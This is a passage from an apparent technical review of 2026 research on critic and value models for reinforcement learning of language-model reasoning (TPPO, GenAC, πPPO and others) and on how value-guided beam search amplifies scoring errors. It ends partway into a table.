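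Li and colleagues infer from the failure of random placement that the positions must be well separated. However, the closest two of three random positions are on average an eighth of the response apart, or 500 tokens in a 4,000-token response, which should be enough to avoid nearly identical gradients. Random placement also weakens the variance penalty, to about two-thirds of its usual size on average. If avoiding nearly identical gradients and weakening the penalty accounted for the benefit of SP3O, random placement should have produced much of that benefit.

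Coverage of the end of the response may matter more. Three random positions miss the last fifth of a response about half the time. In Li and colleagues' results, the extra position at 95% raised accuracy from 44.1% to 45.6% and cut the rate of repetitive output from 18.3% to 1.1%.

Training a critic only at fixed percentages of each response can skew its targets, because those positions depend on the response's final length, which is unknown until the response is finished. Suppose half the continuations of a 3,000-token partial solution end at 3,333 tokens and succeed 90% of the time, while the other half end at 8,000 tokens and succeed 10% of the time. The partial solution's true value is 0.5. But 3,000 tokens is 90% of the way through the short responses, which is a training position, and 37.5% of the way through the long ones, which is not. Only the short responses therefore provide a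 target there, and it averages 0.9. A real critic also learns from nearby positions in the long responses, which would reduce the error. At λ = 1, such an error adds noise to the policy's updates without biasing their average.

### A false claim that the critic missed

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the SP3O study, proposed a different correction. They first measured a PPO critic's sign accuracy, which is how often its value estimates change in the same direction as Monte Carlo estimates. With Qwen3-8B-Base, sign accuracy fell from 50.34% at the first checkpoint to 45.91% at the last.

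The earlier false claim, "The only solution is x=0", shows how such an error affects credit. The policy had correctly reduced part of the problem to sin²x = 0, which every multiple of π solves. The claim cut the Monte Carlo value by 0.992, from almost certain success to almost certain failure, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.036.

At λ = 1, the advantage is R minus the estimate, so the advantages at two points differ by the change in the estimate between them. In a failed response, accurate estimates would give the false claim an advantage close to −1 and the text after it an advantage close to 0. With this critic, the claim receives a slightly higher advantage than the text that follows, so PPO would penalise the mistake no more than the harmless steps after it.

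A critic can score below 50% agreement without having learned the opposite of the truth, because true changes average zero but rises and falls can differ in number. For example, a value of 0.9 may rise to 1 nine times out of ten and fall to 0 once, and a critic whose estimates always drifted downward would then be right one time in ten. The set of comparisons also changed during training, because the measure leaves out pairs of points with identical Monte Carlo values. In the PPO run, the number of pairs left fell from 2,765 to 1,991 out of 4,096.

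### Adding up changes in log-odds

Wang and colleagues' correction, Tracking-Value PPO or TPPO, starts from Bayes' rule. Let V be the value before a token a, and V′ the value after it. Write P(a | success) for the probability of the token among continuations that will succeed, P(a | failure) for its probability among those that will fail, and P(a) for its overall probability. Then

V′ = V × P(a | success) / P(a)

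1 − V′ = (1 − V) × P(a | failure) / P(a)

Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(a):

V′ / (1 − V′) = V / (1 − V) × P(a | success) / P(a | failure)

The ratio V / (1 − V) is the odds of success. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each token adds an amount to the log-odds. This amount is positive if the token is more common in continuations that succeed than in those that fail.

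Suppose the value is 0.6, so the odds of success are 1.5. The policy then makes a false claim that occurs in 2% of the continuations that succeed and 27% of those that fail. This multiplies the odds by 2/27, giving 1/9, or a value of 0.1. In log-odds, the claim adds −2.60 to 0.41, giving −2.20.

An ordinary critic estimates the value afresh at every position. The TPPO critic outputs an amount f(t) at each position, adds up the amounts so far and converts the total into a probability:

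estimate at position t = 1 / (1 + e^−S(t)), where S(t) = f(1) + f(2) + … + f(t)

The first output sets the initial log-odds, and each later output changes them. Training uses cross-entropy between the estimates and the final outcome, so it needs no labels for individual steps and no extra continuations.

The Bayesian equation does not guarantee correct outputs, because any sequence of estimates between 0 and 1, including a flat critic's, can be written as a sum of changes in log-odds. The TPPO critic differs from an ordinary critic in how it learns. Each output affects the estimates at its own position and all later ones, rather than a single estimate, and its gradient is the sum of their errors. If a successful response has T positions and every estimate is 0.5, the first output has a gradient of −0.5, an output halfway through about −0.25, and the last one −0.5/T. Outputs therefore receive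 different gradients even though all positions share one outcome. Changes also carry forward to later estimates, so once the critic has lowered its estimate after a mistake, it doesn't have to recognise the mistake again at every later token.

Published statistics on the critic's outputs suggest that its estimates still change gradually. The first output averaged −0.027 with a standard deviation of 0.005, so the critic started at about 0.49 on almost every problem, regardless of difficulty. Some of the later change in its estimates must therefore reflect information about the problem's difficulty, not the effect of particular steps. The later outputs had a standard deviation of only 0.002. Even if all of that variation across an 8,192-token response came from a single token, that token would change the log-odds by about 0.19, or the value by less than 0.05, whereas a fall of 0.992 in value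 requires a change of at least 11 in log-odds.

### A small gain in tracking and a large gain in accuracy

To test the critic alone, Wang and colleagues froze the policy and trained three critics on its responses. The table shows how often each agreed with the direction of the Monte Carlo change:

| Critic and loss | All nonzero changes (%) | Changes above one standard error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, squared error | 50.51 | 51.19 |
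| Ordinary, cross-entropy | 50.70 | 51.14 |
| TPPO, cross-entropy | 52.71 | 53.94 |

The TPPO critic scored two to three points higher than the ordinary critic trained with the same loss, but it was still wrong on nearly half of the changes. In full training, however, TPPO raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from PPO's 34.6% to 41.6% with Qwen3-4B-Base, and from 37.5% to 45.9% with Qwen3-8B-Base. TPPO also improved on PPO in scientific coding, in an arithmetic puzzle and with a small Llama model.

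Part of the gap may come from how agreement is measured. Where the true value hardly changes, the direction of the Monte Carlo change is mostly noise, and even an exact critic would agree with it only about half the time. If half of the tested changes were of this kind, an overall agreement of 52.7% would mean 55.4% on the rest, which is still modest.

A more basic difficulty is that the main experiments used λ = 1, where the critic is only a baseline. Better tracking therefore does not change the average policy gradient before PPO's clipping, though it can reduce noise, which can matter a good deal. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO with GRPO on mathematics problems at batch sizes from 4 to 4,096 responses. The best version of PPO led by about two to three points at batch sizes of 4 and 16, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO at 1,024 and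 above, where averaging over the batch already removes much of the noise.

If TPPO worked mainly by reducing noise, its advantage over PPO should be greatest with small batches. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with batches of 64 responses (one per problem) and 512 responses (eight per problem). TPPO outperformed PPO by 7.5 points with the smaller batch and 8.4 with the larger one. These results don't fit the noise-reduction explanation, but two batch sizes are too few to settle the question.

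Also, TPPO's estimates always lie between 0 and 1, while the ordinary critic in the PPO runs can output numbers above 1, which reverse the sign of a correct answer's advantage. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) limits the critic's range as one of several changes that together improved a strong baseline. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an ordinary critic with bounded outputs and cross-entropy loss did better than standard PPO but worse than TPPO. The bounded range and cross-entropy loss therefore seem to explain some of the gain, and summing the outputs seems to add more. Summing was not enough on its own, since a TPPO critic trained with squared error deteriorated early.

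Wang and colleagues cite another measurement as evidence of better credit assignment. They calculated reference advantages from the Monte Carlo values and checked how often each critic's advantages had the same sign. From the second checkpoint on, TPPO led PPO by 15 to 20 points. But when all the continuations from a point have the same outcome as the original response, the reference advantage is exactly zero, and the scoring counts almost any critic as wrong. Such points were probably more common under PPO, because more of its neighbouring points had identical Monte Carlo values, which usually means that success or failure was already certain. The difference between the methods in the share of identical pairs almost matches TPPO's lead:

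| Training step | TPPO's lead in sign agreement (points) | Extra identical pairs under PPO (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 15.3 | 13.8 |
| 300 | 16.6 | 14.8 |
| 400 | 19.9 | 19.8 |
| 500 | 19.4 | 19.0 |

The lead therefore probably reflects the policies more than the critics. The outcomes of TPPO's responses stayed uncertain for longer. Wang and colleagues also report that the TPPO policy kept more variety in its token choices and had smaller gradients. More stable training could raise benchmark accuracy without much improvement in tracking, but this doesn't explain why the new critic made training more stable.

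Part of TPPO's 8.4-point gain may also come from correcting a PPO baseline that was performing poorly. In the SP3O study, ordinary PPO brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 48.5% on essentially the same seven benchmarks, higher than TPPO's 45.9%. The untrained model scored about 23% in both studies, so the tests seem similarly difficult, but the training problems and other settings differed.

Tracking should matter most when λ is low, because the critic's changes then determine the advantages directly. TPPO kept its lead over PPO when Wang and colleagues lowered the policy's λ to 0.95 and to 0, in the last case giving all tokens in a segment the same advantage. A clearer contrast comes from Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on 1,024 responses, using either an ordinary critic or one that also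 reads other attempts at the same problem. Both critics stayed frozen. In the middle third of a response, the ordinary critic's squared error was 0.29, worse than a constant guess of 0.5 could ever be, and the other critic's was 0.12. The policies' accuracy on AIME 2025 was:

| λ for the policy | Ordinary critic (%) | More accurate critic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 17.3 | 16.6 |
| 0 | 11.5 | 29.3 |

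Better estimates made no clear difference at λ = 0.99 but a very large one at λ = 0. Manvi and colleagues explain the first result by noting that a high λ relies on the final reward instead of the critic. That cannot be the whole reason in long responses, because at λ = 0.99 a reward 1,000 tokens away has a weight of only 0.00004. The advantage is then mostly a weighted sum of changes in the critic's estimates over the next few hundred tokens. This sum smooths out the ordinary critic's random fluctuations, but it also spreads the credit for one decisive token over the many tokens before it, which would lose much of the better critic's precision.

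## Critics that reason first or see reference solutions

SP3O and TPPO change how a critic learns from outcomes, but the critic still scores each partial solution in one pass through the network, from the text alone. To do this well, it has to judge whether the reasoning so far is sound and predict what the policy will do next. Its estimates may be poor because a single pass allows too little computation, or because the text contains too little information. In 2026, one group tried to fix the first problem by letting the critic write out its reasoning before giving a score. Others tried to fix the second by showing it a reference solution or other attempts at the same problem.

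### Do larger critics help?

Shan and colleagues tested whether critics simply lack ability, in which case larger ones should do better. They used ordinary scalar-head critics of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each critic learned to estimate values for the same frozen policy, Qwen3-8B-Base. They trained every size with ten random seeds and checked the estimates on 14,190 partial solutions, using 16 continuations of each partial solution as the reference.

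The average error was about the same at every critic size, and it varied sharply between seeds. This may partly reflect the training settings. The researchers chose a learning rate and training length separately for each size, and for the two largest critics they chose the lowest learning rate and the longest training they had tried. A wider search might have found better settings for these two.

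Scalar critics can be useful in much larger models. Shen and colleagues, whose method includes pretraining on answers from several policies, compared it with a modern variant of GRPO. With a 397-billion-parameter model, their method averaged 87.3% on five benchmarks and the GRPO variant averaged 85.1%. With a 35-billion-parameter model, the averages on seven benchmarks were 80.5% and 76.4%, although in that run the critic also helped select problems of medium difficulty for training. They did not measure how the critic's error changes with model size, so their results do not contradict Shan and colleagues' finding that this error stays flat.

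### The complexity argument

Shan and colleagues suggest a theoretical reason why size may not help. Their argument combines two results from complexity theory, which studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the length of the input.

In *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Feng and Zhong (2023) constructed families of decision problems in which computing the optimal value is P-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. Such problems seem to require many steps that each depend on the one before, as in running a long program.

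The other result limits what a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can compute in one pass. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) shows that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length by performing many operations in parallel. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, as most theorists believe, no such transformer can compute the values in Feng and Zhong's hardest families in a single pass. Adding parameters would not change this, but writing intermediate steps would, because each written token gives the network another pass that can build on earlier results. With enough steps, it could solve any problem in P.

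The argument depends on a separation between TC⁰ and P that remains unproved, but a larger problem is that it has limited relevance to actual critics. Feng and Zhong built their problem families to be hard, and contest mathematics may not resemble them. Their result concerns the value under the best possible policy, whereas a critic estimates the value under the current one. The result also rules out only a model that is exactly right in every case, and a critic just has to give good approximations in most cases.

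The theory also describes inputs that grow without limit, so it does not predict that error will stay flat between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters on problems of ordinary length, especially since the larger models also have more layers. The reasoning in the proofs can grow with the input, while Shan and colleagues limited their critic to 1,024 tokens. The theory makes it plausible that reasoning would help, but experiments are needed to test this.

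### A critic that writes before it scores

In Generative Actor-Critic, or GenAC (April 2026), Shan and colleagues replaced the scalar head with text generation. The critic reads the problem and partial solution, writes a short analysis, and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10. Dividing by 10 gives the value estimate.

Shan and colleagues prompt the critic to judge how difficult the problem is, infer the policy's abilities from what it has written, look for progress, errors or confusion, and then estimate the chance of success. They also include the policy's size and recent average success rate in the prompt, for example 8 billion parameters and 0.29, and call these hints In-Context Conditioning. They update the average during training, which gives the critic some indication when the policy improves.

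Training has three stages. The critic first learns to imitate analyses that GPT-5 wrote for 12,800 partial solutions. It then practises on a frozen policy, much like a scalar critic in value pretraining, but by reinforcement learning. For an estimate v and an outcome r, its reward is

1 − (r − v)²

The critic does best on average by giving the true probability of success, as with the squared-error loss. It gets zero for an unreadable answer. In the last stage, the critic and the policy train together.

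The mean squared errors after each stage show that most of the accuracy comes from real outcomes:

| | With hints | Without hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, untrained for the task | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, untrained | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| After imitating GPT-5 | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.051 | 0.058 |

The untrained Qwen model did worse than a constant guess of 0.5, whose error cannot exceed 0.25. Imitation brought its accuracy close to GPT-5's but not above it. Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage reached an error of 0.056, so imitation mainly kept the length of the analyses stable.

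The hints seem to help even after training, but it is unclear by how much. The policy was frozen, so its size and average success rate barely varied across partial solutions, and a critic trained on that policy could have learned them without the hints. The hints should matter more once the policy starts to change.

Unlike the scalar critics, the generative critics improved steadily with size and varied much less between seeds. In a separate comparison on the training distribution, the generative critic's error was 0.053 and the scalar critic's was 0.067. Noise in the reference values contributes at most 0.016 to each figure. On problems from the 2024 AIME, the generative critic's error was 0.025 and the scalar critic's was 0.052.

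These comparisons do not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the generative critic also keeps the language model's original output layer, is trained differently, and scores segments instead of tokens. Testing a version that gives its 0–10 score immediately would show how much the written analysis adds, but Shan and colleagues did not do this.

### Ranking and final accuracy

To test ranking, the researchers sampled up to eight candidate segments for each of 1,024 problems and estimated each candidate's value from 32 continuations. The table shows how often each critic gave its highest score to the best candidate:

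| Candidates | Chance (%) | Scalar critic (%) | Generative critic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0 | 60.4 | 71.1 |
| 4 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 49.2 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 20.4 | 33.2 |

The generative critic was 10 to 13 points better throughout, but with eight candidates it still missed the best one two-thirds of the time. Some of these misses are probably near-ties that 32 continuations can't resolve. The critic is also limited to eleven possible scores, so it will often give several candidates the same score and can't reflect the small changes in value that most steps produce.

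The policy's final accuracy improved less than the ranking did. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, GenAC reached 51.90%, compared with 50.39% for VC-PPO, which uses a pretrained scalar critic, and 50.22% for GRPO. Two more runs of VC-PPO scored 51.23% and 50.93%, bringing its three-run average to 50.85%. GenAC's lead over that average is about one point, but GenAC has only one run. Most of GenAC's lead over the first VC-PPO run comes from two small sets of contest problems, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The two methods were almost equal on MATH500 and AIME 2025.

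A modest gain is unsurprising because the experiments used λ = 1, where a better critic only reduces noise, and eight answers per problem, which already average out some of that noise. GenAC's more accurate estimates might matter more at a lower λ, as better estimates did for Manvi and colleagues, but Shan and colleagues did not test lower values.

GenAC also requires a lot of computation. It scores a response about every 120 tokens and writes about 300 tokens of analysis each time, so the critic writes two and a half times as much text as the policy. Shan and colleagues estimate that each training step takes 2.1 times as much computation as PPO, or 3.8 times as much as GRPO. Sampling four continuations after every segment, as in VinePPO, would take 4.3 times as much as PPO. By the same formula, scoring a 4,000-token response at 5 points instead of 33 would reduce GenAC's computation to about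 1.2 times that of PPO, but Shan and colleagues did not test how well the policy learns from so few scores.

### Showing the critic other attempts

Liang and colleagues start from the other explanation, that the critic lacks information. Their method, πPPO (September 2026), keeps the scalar head and the single pass but adds graded attempts at the same problem to the critic's input. These attempts require no extra generation, since the policy already writes eight answers to each problem and the checker grades them all.

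For each answer, the critic usually sees one correct and one incorrect attempt from the other seven. In the paper's example, the problem gives x + y = 25 and xy = 126 and asks for |x − y|. The two attempts agree until they expand (x − y)², where one correctly subtracts 4xy from (x + y)² and the other subtracts only 2xy. A critic that sees both can check which expansion the new answer uses. If the other seven attempts all succeeded, the critic sees two correct ones, and if they all failed, it sees two incorrect ones and the reference answer.

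The critic must not see the graded copy of the answer it is scoring. If it did, it could read the grade and output 1 throughout every correct answer and 0 throughout every wrong one. Its explained variance would be perfect, but every advantage, R − V̂, would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. At λ = 1, the critic can see the other attempts because the policy samples them independently of this answer, so the critic's estimate is still a valid baseline.

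The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that discards problems whose sampled answers all succeed or all fail.

| Method | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 43.5 | 47.9 |
| GRPO | 45.2 | 48.3 |
| DAPO | 46.2 | 49.3 |
| πPPO | 50.3 | 51.6 |
| πPPO with a much smaller critic | 47.8 | 49.9 |
| πPPO without the grades | 44.1 | 48.8 |
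| πPPO with two attempts of the same outcome | 43.6 | 48.6 |
| πPPO with only the reference answer | 45.6 | 48.5 |

The gain depends on showing both a successful and a failed attempt, with their grades. With the 4B policy, removing the grades or showing two attempts with the same outcome left accuracy close to ordinary PPO's. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, so differences of a point or less in the table may be chance.

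With the 4B policy, the full-size critic's explained variance rose from 0.45 under PPO to 0.69. At λ = 1, the variance of the advantages therefore fell from 55% to 31% of the variance of the outcomes. By itself, this reduction has about the same effect as using 1.8 times as many answers per update.

### Information or easier computation?

Liang and colleagues support the method by proving that a critic with extra context can predict outcomes at least as well as one without it. They call the difference an information gap, because the partial solution leaves some uncertainty about the outcome that further evidence might remove. The result is correct, but for a fixed policy the other attempts remove none of this uncertainty. If a partial solution has a value of 0.6, its value is still 0.6 after we learn that two other attempts succeeded, so an exact critic would ignore them.

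The attempts help because real critics are not exact. A correct attempt supplies the answer and a method, so the critic doesn't have to solve the problem in a single pass. An incorrect one shows a mistake this policy tends to make. Together, the attempts also indicate the policy's current ability, which a critic cannot read directly from the policy's weights. Only this indication of ability is strictly new information, and it matters because the policy keeps changing. The rest mostly reduces the critic's computation, so πPPO and GenAC may address much the same weakness.

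The results with small critics fit this interpretation. A 0.6-billion-parameter critic that saw other attempts had an explained variance of 0.655, compared with 0.446 for a four-billion-parameter critic that did not see them. With a worked example in its input, the smaller critic produced better estimates in a single pass.

πPPO's critic estimated the value of whole attempts better than PPO's critic did, but it tracked the effects of individual analysis and calculation steps only weakly. Near the end of a response, its mean squared error was about 0.05, against 0.15 for PPO's critic, and it scored successful attempts above failed ones 94% of the time, against 78%. For analysis and calculation steps, changes in its estimates had a correlation of only about 0.2 with changes in the Monte Carlo values, while changes in the PPO critic's estimates had almost no correlation with them.

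A correlation of 0.2 means that a linear fit to the critic's changes would account for about 4% of the variation in the measured changes. Noise in the Monte Carlo values lowers the correlation, so the critic probably tracks the true changes somewhat better than this. Near the end of a response, however, a critic can estimate values well without following the steps at all, because the response often already contains a final answer that the critic can compare with the one in the correct attempt.

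### Reference answers and solved grids

*Le Critique* (August 2026) treats the kind of context πPPO uses as one case of a general method. It calls a critic with extra inputs a privileged value function. Under its rules for λ = 1, the critic may see a reference answer, a grading guide or an independently written attempt, but not the answer's reward, tokens the policy has yet to write, or feedback that depends on those tokens.

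The experiments used a four-billion-parameter policy and gave the critic different help in each task:

- In Reasoning Gym, a mixture of short puzzles, the critic saw the correct answer.
- In CodeIO, where the policy predicts a program's input or output, it saw the three other attempts in the group and their rewards.
- In Sudoku, where the policy fills in one cell per turn, it saw the completed grid.

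The privileged critic had higher explained variance than an ordinary critic in every task, and the policy trained with it earned more reward. The improvement was largest in Sudoku. To judge a half-filled grid, an ordinary critic must work out whether the entries so far are compatible with a complete solution, which means solving much of the puzzle. The privileged critic is given the completed grid, so it only has to compare entries. In CodeIO, the ordinary critic was a slightly worse baseline than the group average, and the privileged critic was better than both.

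*Le Critique* reports rewards earned during training, averaged over two or three runs, not accuracy on new problems. *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, also from August 2026, shows that the two can diverge. In its mathematics experiments, the critic saw the reference answer. With only 1,460 training problems, the policy's training reward rose faster, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 peaked earlier and then declined, a sign of overfitting. With about 40,300 problems, both improved. On open-ended prompts that a language model graded against a list of criteria, showing the critic those criteria raised its explained variance but did not improve the policy.

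The paper also notes that a reference answer does not change the ideal value function, because the problem already determines the answer. Seeing the answer can help the critic only by making its computation easier. *Le Critique* likewise acknowledges that extra context can help even if the critic could in principle have worked it out, and that too much can make the critic worse.

### Scoring without graded attempts

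After training, the policy works without this extra input, because it never received the reference answers or the other attempts and can write solutions without a critic. The extra input becomes a problem when someone wants to keep the critic and use its scores to guide a search on new problems.

GenAC's critic can do this because it needs only the problem, the partial solution and a description of the policy. But the stated success rate may be wrong for a new set of problems, and each score requires about 300 tokens of analysis. Ordinary scalar critics need no extra input either. The critics of πPPO and *Le Critique* are designed to use material that is missing on a new problem. The policy could write several attempts, but without an automatic checker, such as a test suite for a program or a proof checker, nobody would know which were correct. If a checker is available at the time of use,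 a system could grade a few finished attempts and show them to the critic while it guides further ones. Neither paper tests this.

A critic can also learn to score with or without a reference solution. Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Critic More*, trained such a critic on olympiad proofs, with the policy and critic sharing a single network. When an earlier attempt had solved the problem, the critic trained on the same target twice, once with that solution in the prompt and once without it. It answers immediately with a number from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so scoring takes little compute. Its error was lower with the reference solution than without it at all four checkpoints tested.

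Their method relies on the critic far more than GenAC or πPPO does. From a partial proof, the policy writes 16 continuations of up to 10,000 tokens, and the critic scores the unfinished ones where they stop. Each continuation's advantage is its score minus the average of the 16. This is the λ = 0 case, so the critic's errors can bias the policy. To limit this bias, the program uses the critic on a problem only once the policy has solved that problem at least once, the critic's latest measured error on it is below 0.18, and the critic's average error over recent problems is below 0.20. Until then, every continuation runs to the end and receives a real grade.

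With these checks, the policy reached a peak score of 20.6% on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-level proof problems, compared with 18.5% for GRPO. It passed GRPO's peak using 2.5 times less computation to generate answers. The check on individual problems seems essential. In a variant that used the critic on every problem once its average error was low enough, the score fell from 13.6% to 13.1% between steps 30 and 40. A similar run with the check reached 15.3% by step 40.

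The check works only on problems whose outcomes the program has already measured, so it offers no protection on new ones. Even on problems that had passed the check, the critic's direct scores for partial proofs were off by 0.21 on average at step 80. Wen and colleagues propose using the critic to guide a beam search over 10,000-token chunks, but they have not tried it.

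## How search guided by value estimates amplifies their errors

In reinforcement learning with λ = 1, a critic's errors largely cancel out over many updates. They don't cancel out this way in a search, which compares a few partial solutions, continues those with the highest scores and discards the rest. One wrong comparison can therefore remove the only attempt that would have succeeded. Choosing the highest score also favours candidates that the value model overrates.

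### Three ways to search

Step-level beam search depends on two numbers: the beam width b, which is how many partial solutions the program keeps, and K, which is how many candidates it compares at each step. It works as follows:

1. The policy writes K different first steps.
2. A value model or process reward model scores each one.
3. The program keeps the b highest-scoring partial solutions and discards the others.
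4. The policy writes K/b next steps for each partial solution that remains.
5. The program repeats the scoring and selection until all b solutions are finished or reach a length limit.

With b = 4 and K = 32, the policy writes eight next steps for each of four partial solutions. The program keeps four of these 32 candidates and permanently discards the rest. It doesn't have to keep one from each partial solution, so all four may continue the same one.

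Best-first search keeps every partial solution in a list and always continues the one with the highest score, whatever its length, so it can go back to an earlier alternative. But it compares partial solutions of different lengths, so scores that tend to rise or fall with length will distort the ranking.

Monte Carlo tree search can guide a model as it writes an answer, as well as supply training targets. It averages the scores within each branch, so a single inflated score has less influence. Some versions use the value model to score unfinished solutions, while others have the policy finish each solution and score only the result.

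Researchers usually compare these searches with two simpler methods. Repeated sampling generates several complete solutions independently. Best-of-N does the same and then returns the one with the highest score.

### Why guidance helps when attempts are few

Suppose a problem takes five steps, the policy gets each step right half the time, and any wrong step ruins the solution. One attempt succeeds 3% of the time, and at least one of eight attempts succeeds 22% of the time. A beam search with b = 1 and eight candidates per step generates about as much text as eight attempts. If its scorer always picks a right step when there is one, the search succeeds 98% of the time, because it fails only when all eight candidates for some step are wrong. Even with a scorer that picks a right step 80% of the time, the search succeeds 33% of the time.

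The advantage grows with the length of the solution, since the chance of getting every step right in one attempt shrinks exponentially. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a beam search that ranks partial solutions by the policy's own probabilities. The main search term in its guarantee grows only polynomially with length, while the known guarantees for best-of-N can require a number of samples that grows exponentially.

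Their proof relies on the strong assumption that the correct partial solution is on average clearly more probable than every alternative. Without it, they construct a case where a beam search of width 1 discards the correct path at least three-quarters of the time, however many samples it draws. They also show how sampling noise can displace a correct path. The search estimates each token's probability from how often the token appears in a sample, so a very rare token that happens to appear once looks much more probable than it is. Ignoring tokens below a minimum frequency greatly reduces the number of samples needed.

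### The highest score is usually too high

Suppose ten partial solutions have the same value and a scorer makes an independent error on each. The one with the highest score is the one with the most favourable error. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calls this the winner's curse. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest score among ten candidates is too high by 1.5 standard deviations on average, and the highest among a hundred by 2.5. A candidate with an exact score would beat nine with noisy scores only if all nine had errors below zero, which happens about once in 500 trials.

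Selection bias can also hide real differences. Suppose one good partial solution has a value of 0.6, the other, poor ones have a value of 0.4, and the scorer's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score among the poor candidates averages 0.55 when there are nine of them, below the good candidate's average of 0.60, but rises above it to 0.65 when there are 99. The table also includes a pool of 100 with ten good candidates.

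| Pool | Highest score among good candidates | Highest score among poor candidates | Search picks a good one | Random choice picks a good one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 good, 9 poor | 0.60 | 0.55 | 67% | 10% |
| 1 good, 99 poor | 0.60 | 0.65 | 32% | 1% |
| 10 good, 90 poor | 0.75 | 0.65 | 93% | 10% |

Adding 90 poor candidates to the first pool halves the chance of picking the good one. But a policy that samples ten times as many next steps will usually get about ten times as many good ones, as in the last row. The search is then more likely to pick a good one, even though the winning score is more inflated. As long as the errors have the same spread for good and poor candidates, a higher score always makes a candidate more likely to be good, and enlarging the pool this way helps.

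A larger pool can lead to worse choices if the errors are larger for poor candidates. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 for poor candidates and still 0.1 for good ones, and one candidate in ten is good. Of the candidates that score above 0.7, 21% are good, so moderate selection helps. Of those above 0.9, only 2.4% are good, which is worse than choosing at random. A small pool rarely contains a score that high, but a large one usually does. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) derives the same effect for finished answers. When scores are normally distributed and those of incorrect answers vary enough, more samples can lower accuracy.

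### A predicted limit on beam width

In March 2026, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, used selection bias to predict how wide a beam should be. They assume that one of n candidates is correct, that its quality exceeds that of all the others by Δ, and that every score has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The highest score among the incorrect candidates is then too high by roughly σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). Setting this equal to Δ gives the largest useful pool:

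n = 1 + e^(Δ² / 2σ²)

The allowed pool size depends strongly on the scorer's quality. The formula allows two candidates if Δ equals σ, eight if Δ is twice σ, and 91 if Δ is three times σ. In the paper's version of beam search, a width of k produces k² candidates, so the largest widths within these limits are 1, 2 and 9.

Dalal and colleagues point out that the limit is conservative. A beam search loses the correct candidate only if at least k incorrect ones outscore it, and real pools often contain several correct candidates. The approximation also overstates the bias in small pools. In the example with values of 0.6 and 0.4, Δ is twice σ, and it takes about 27 poor candidates for the highest-scoring one to match the good candidate's average score.

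It is less clear that search does harm beyond the limit. Under the paper's assumptions, the correct candidate always has a better chance of winning than any single rival, so choosing the highest score is always better than choosing at random from the same pool. With 99 rivals, the correct candidate wins 32% of the time, compared with 1% for a random choice. The formula shows when the best incorrect candidate tends to outscore the correct one. Explaining why a wider search would do worse than a single sample requires a further assumption, such as that errors are larger for poor candidates or that the scorer systematically prefers them.

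Dalal and colleagues tested widths from 1 to 4 with three models of seven to eight billion parameters. The test was MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. They compared two scorers. One was perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to the policy itself. The other was a process reward model trained on the Math-Shepherd data. The table shows accuracy in percent:

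| Policy | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

The results show that the choice of scorer matters greatly, but they hardly test the formula. Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ, so they inferred each scorer's limit from the results instead of predicting it. With the process reward model, accuracy was highest at the greatest width, so they never observed a turning point. With perplexity, the drops in accuracy for Llama and Mistral are less than twice their combined standard errors, so they could be due to chance. They may also reflect a systematic bias toward predictable text, which can't be modeled as independent noise.

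Their practical advice, which does not depend on the formula, is to compare widths of 1 and 2 on a small set of problems and check how far apart the top scores are. In one subject, the two highest perplexity scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of selections, so the choice between them was often close to arbitrary.

### When repeated sampling overtakes guided search

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested much larger searches. They used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They scored partial solutions with either an outcome-supervised value model (OVM), which learns from a single final outcome copied to every step, or a process reward model trained on the Math-Shepherd data. The search kept up to 32 partial solutions and generated eight next steps for each. They measured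 coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was correct.

Guided search did better when each method produced one solution, but repeated sampling improved faster as the number of solutions grew. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook OVM guidance at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. On GSM8K, guidance from the process reward model led by more than 20 points at one solution, but repeated sampling was ahead at 16 and led by about five points at 32. The next table shows the difference in coverage, in percentage points, between guided search and repeated sampling with DeepSeekMath. MATH problems range from Level 1, the easiest, to Level 5.

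| MATH problems | OVM, 1 solution | OVM, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
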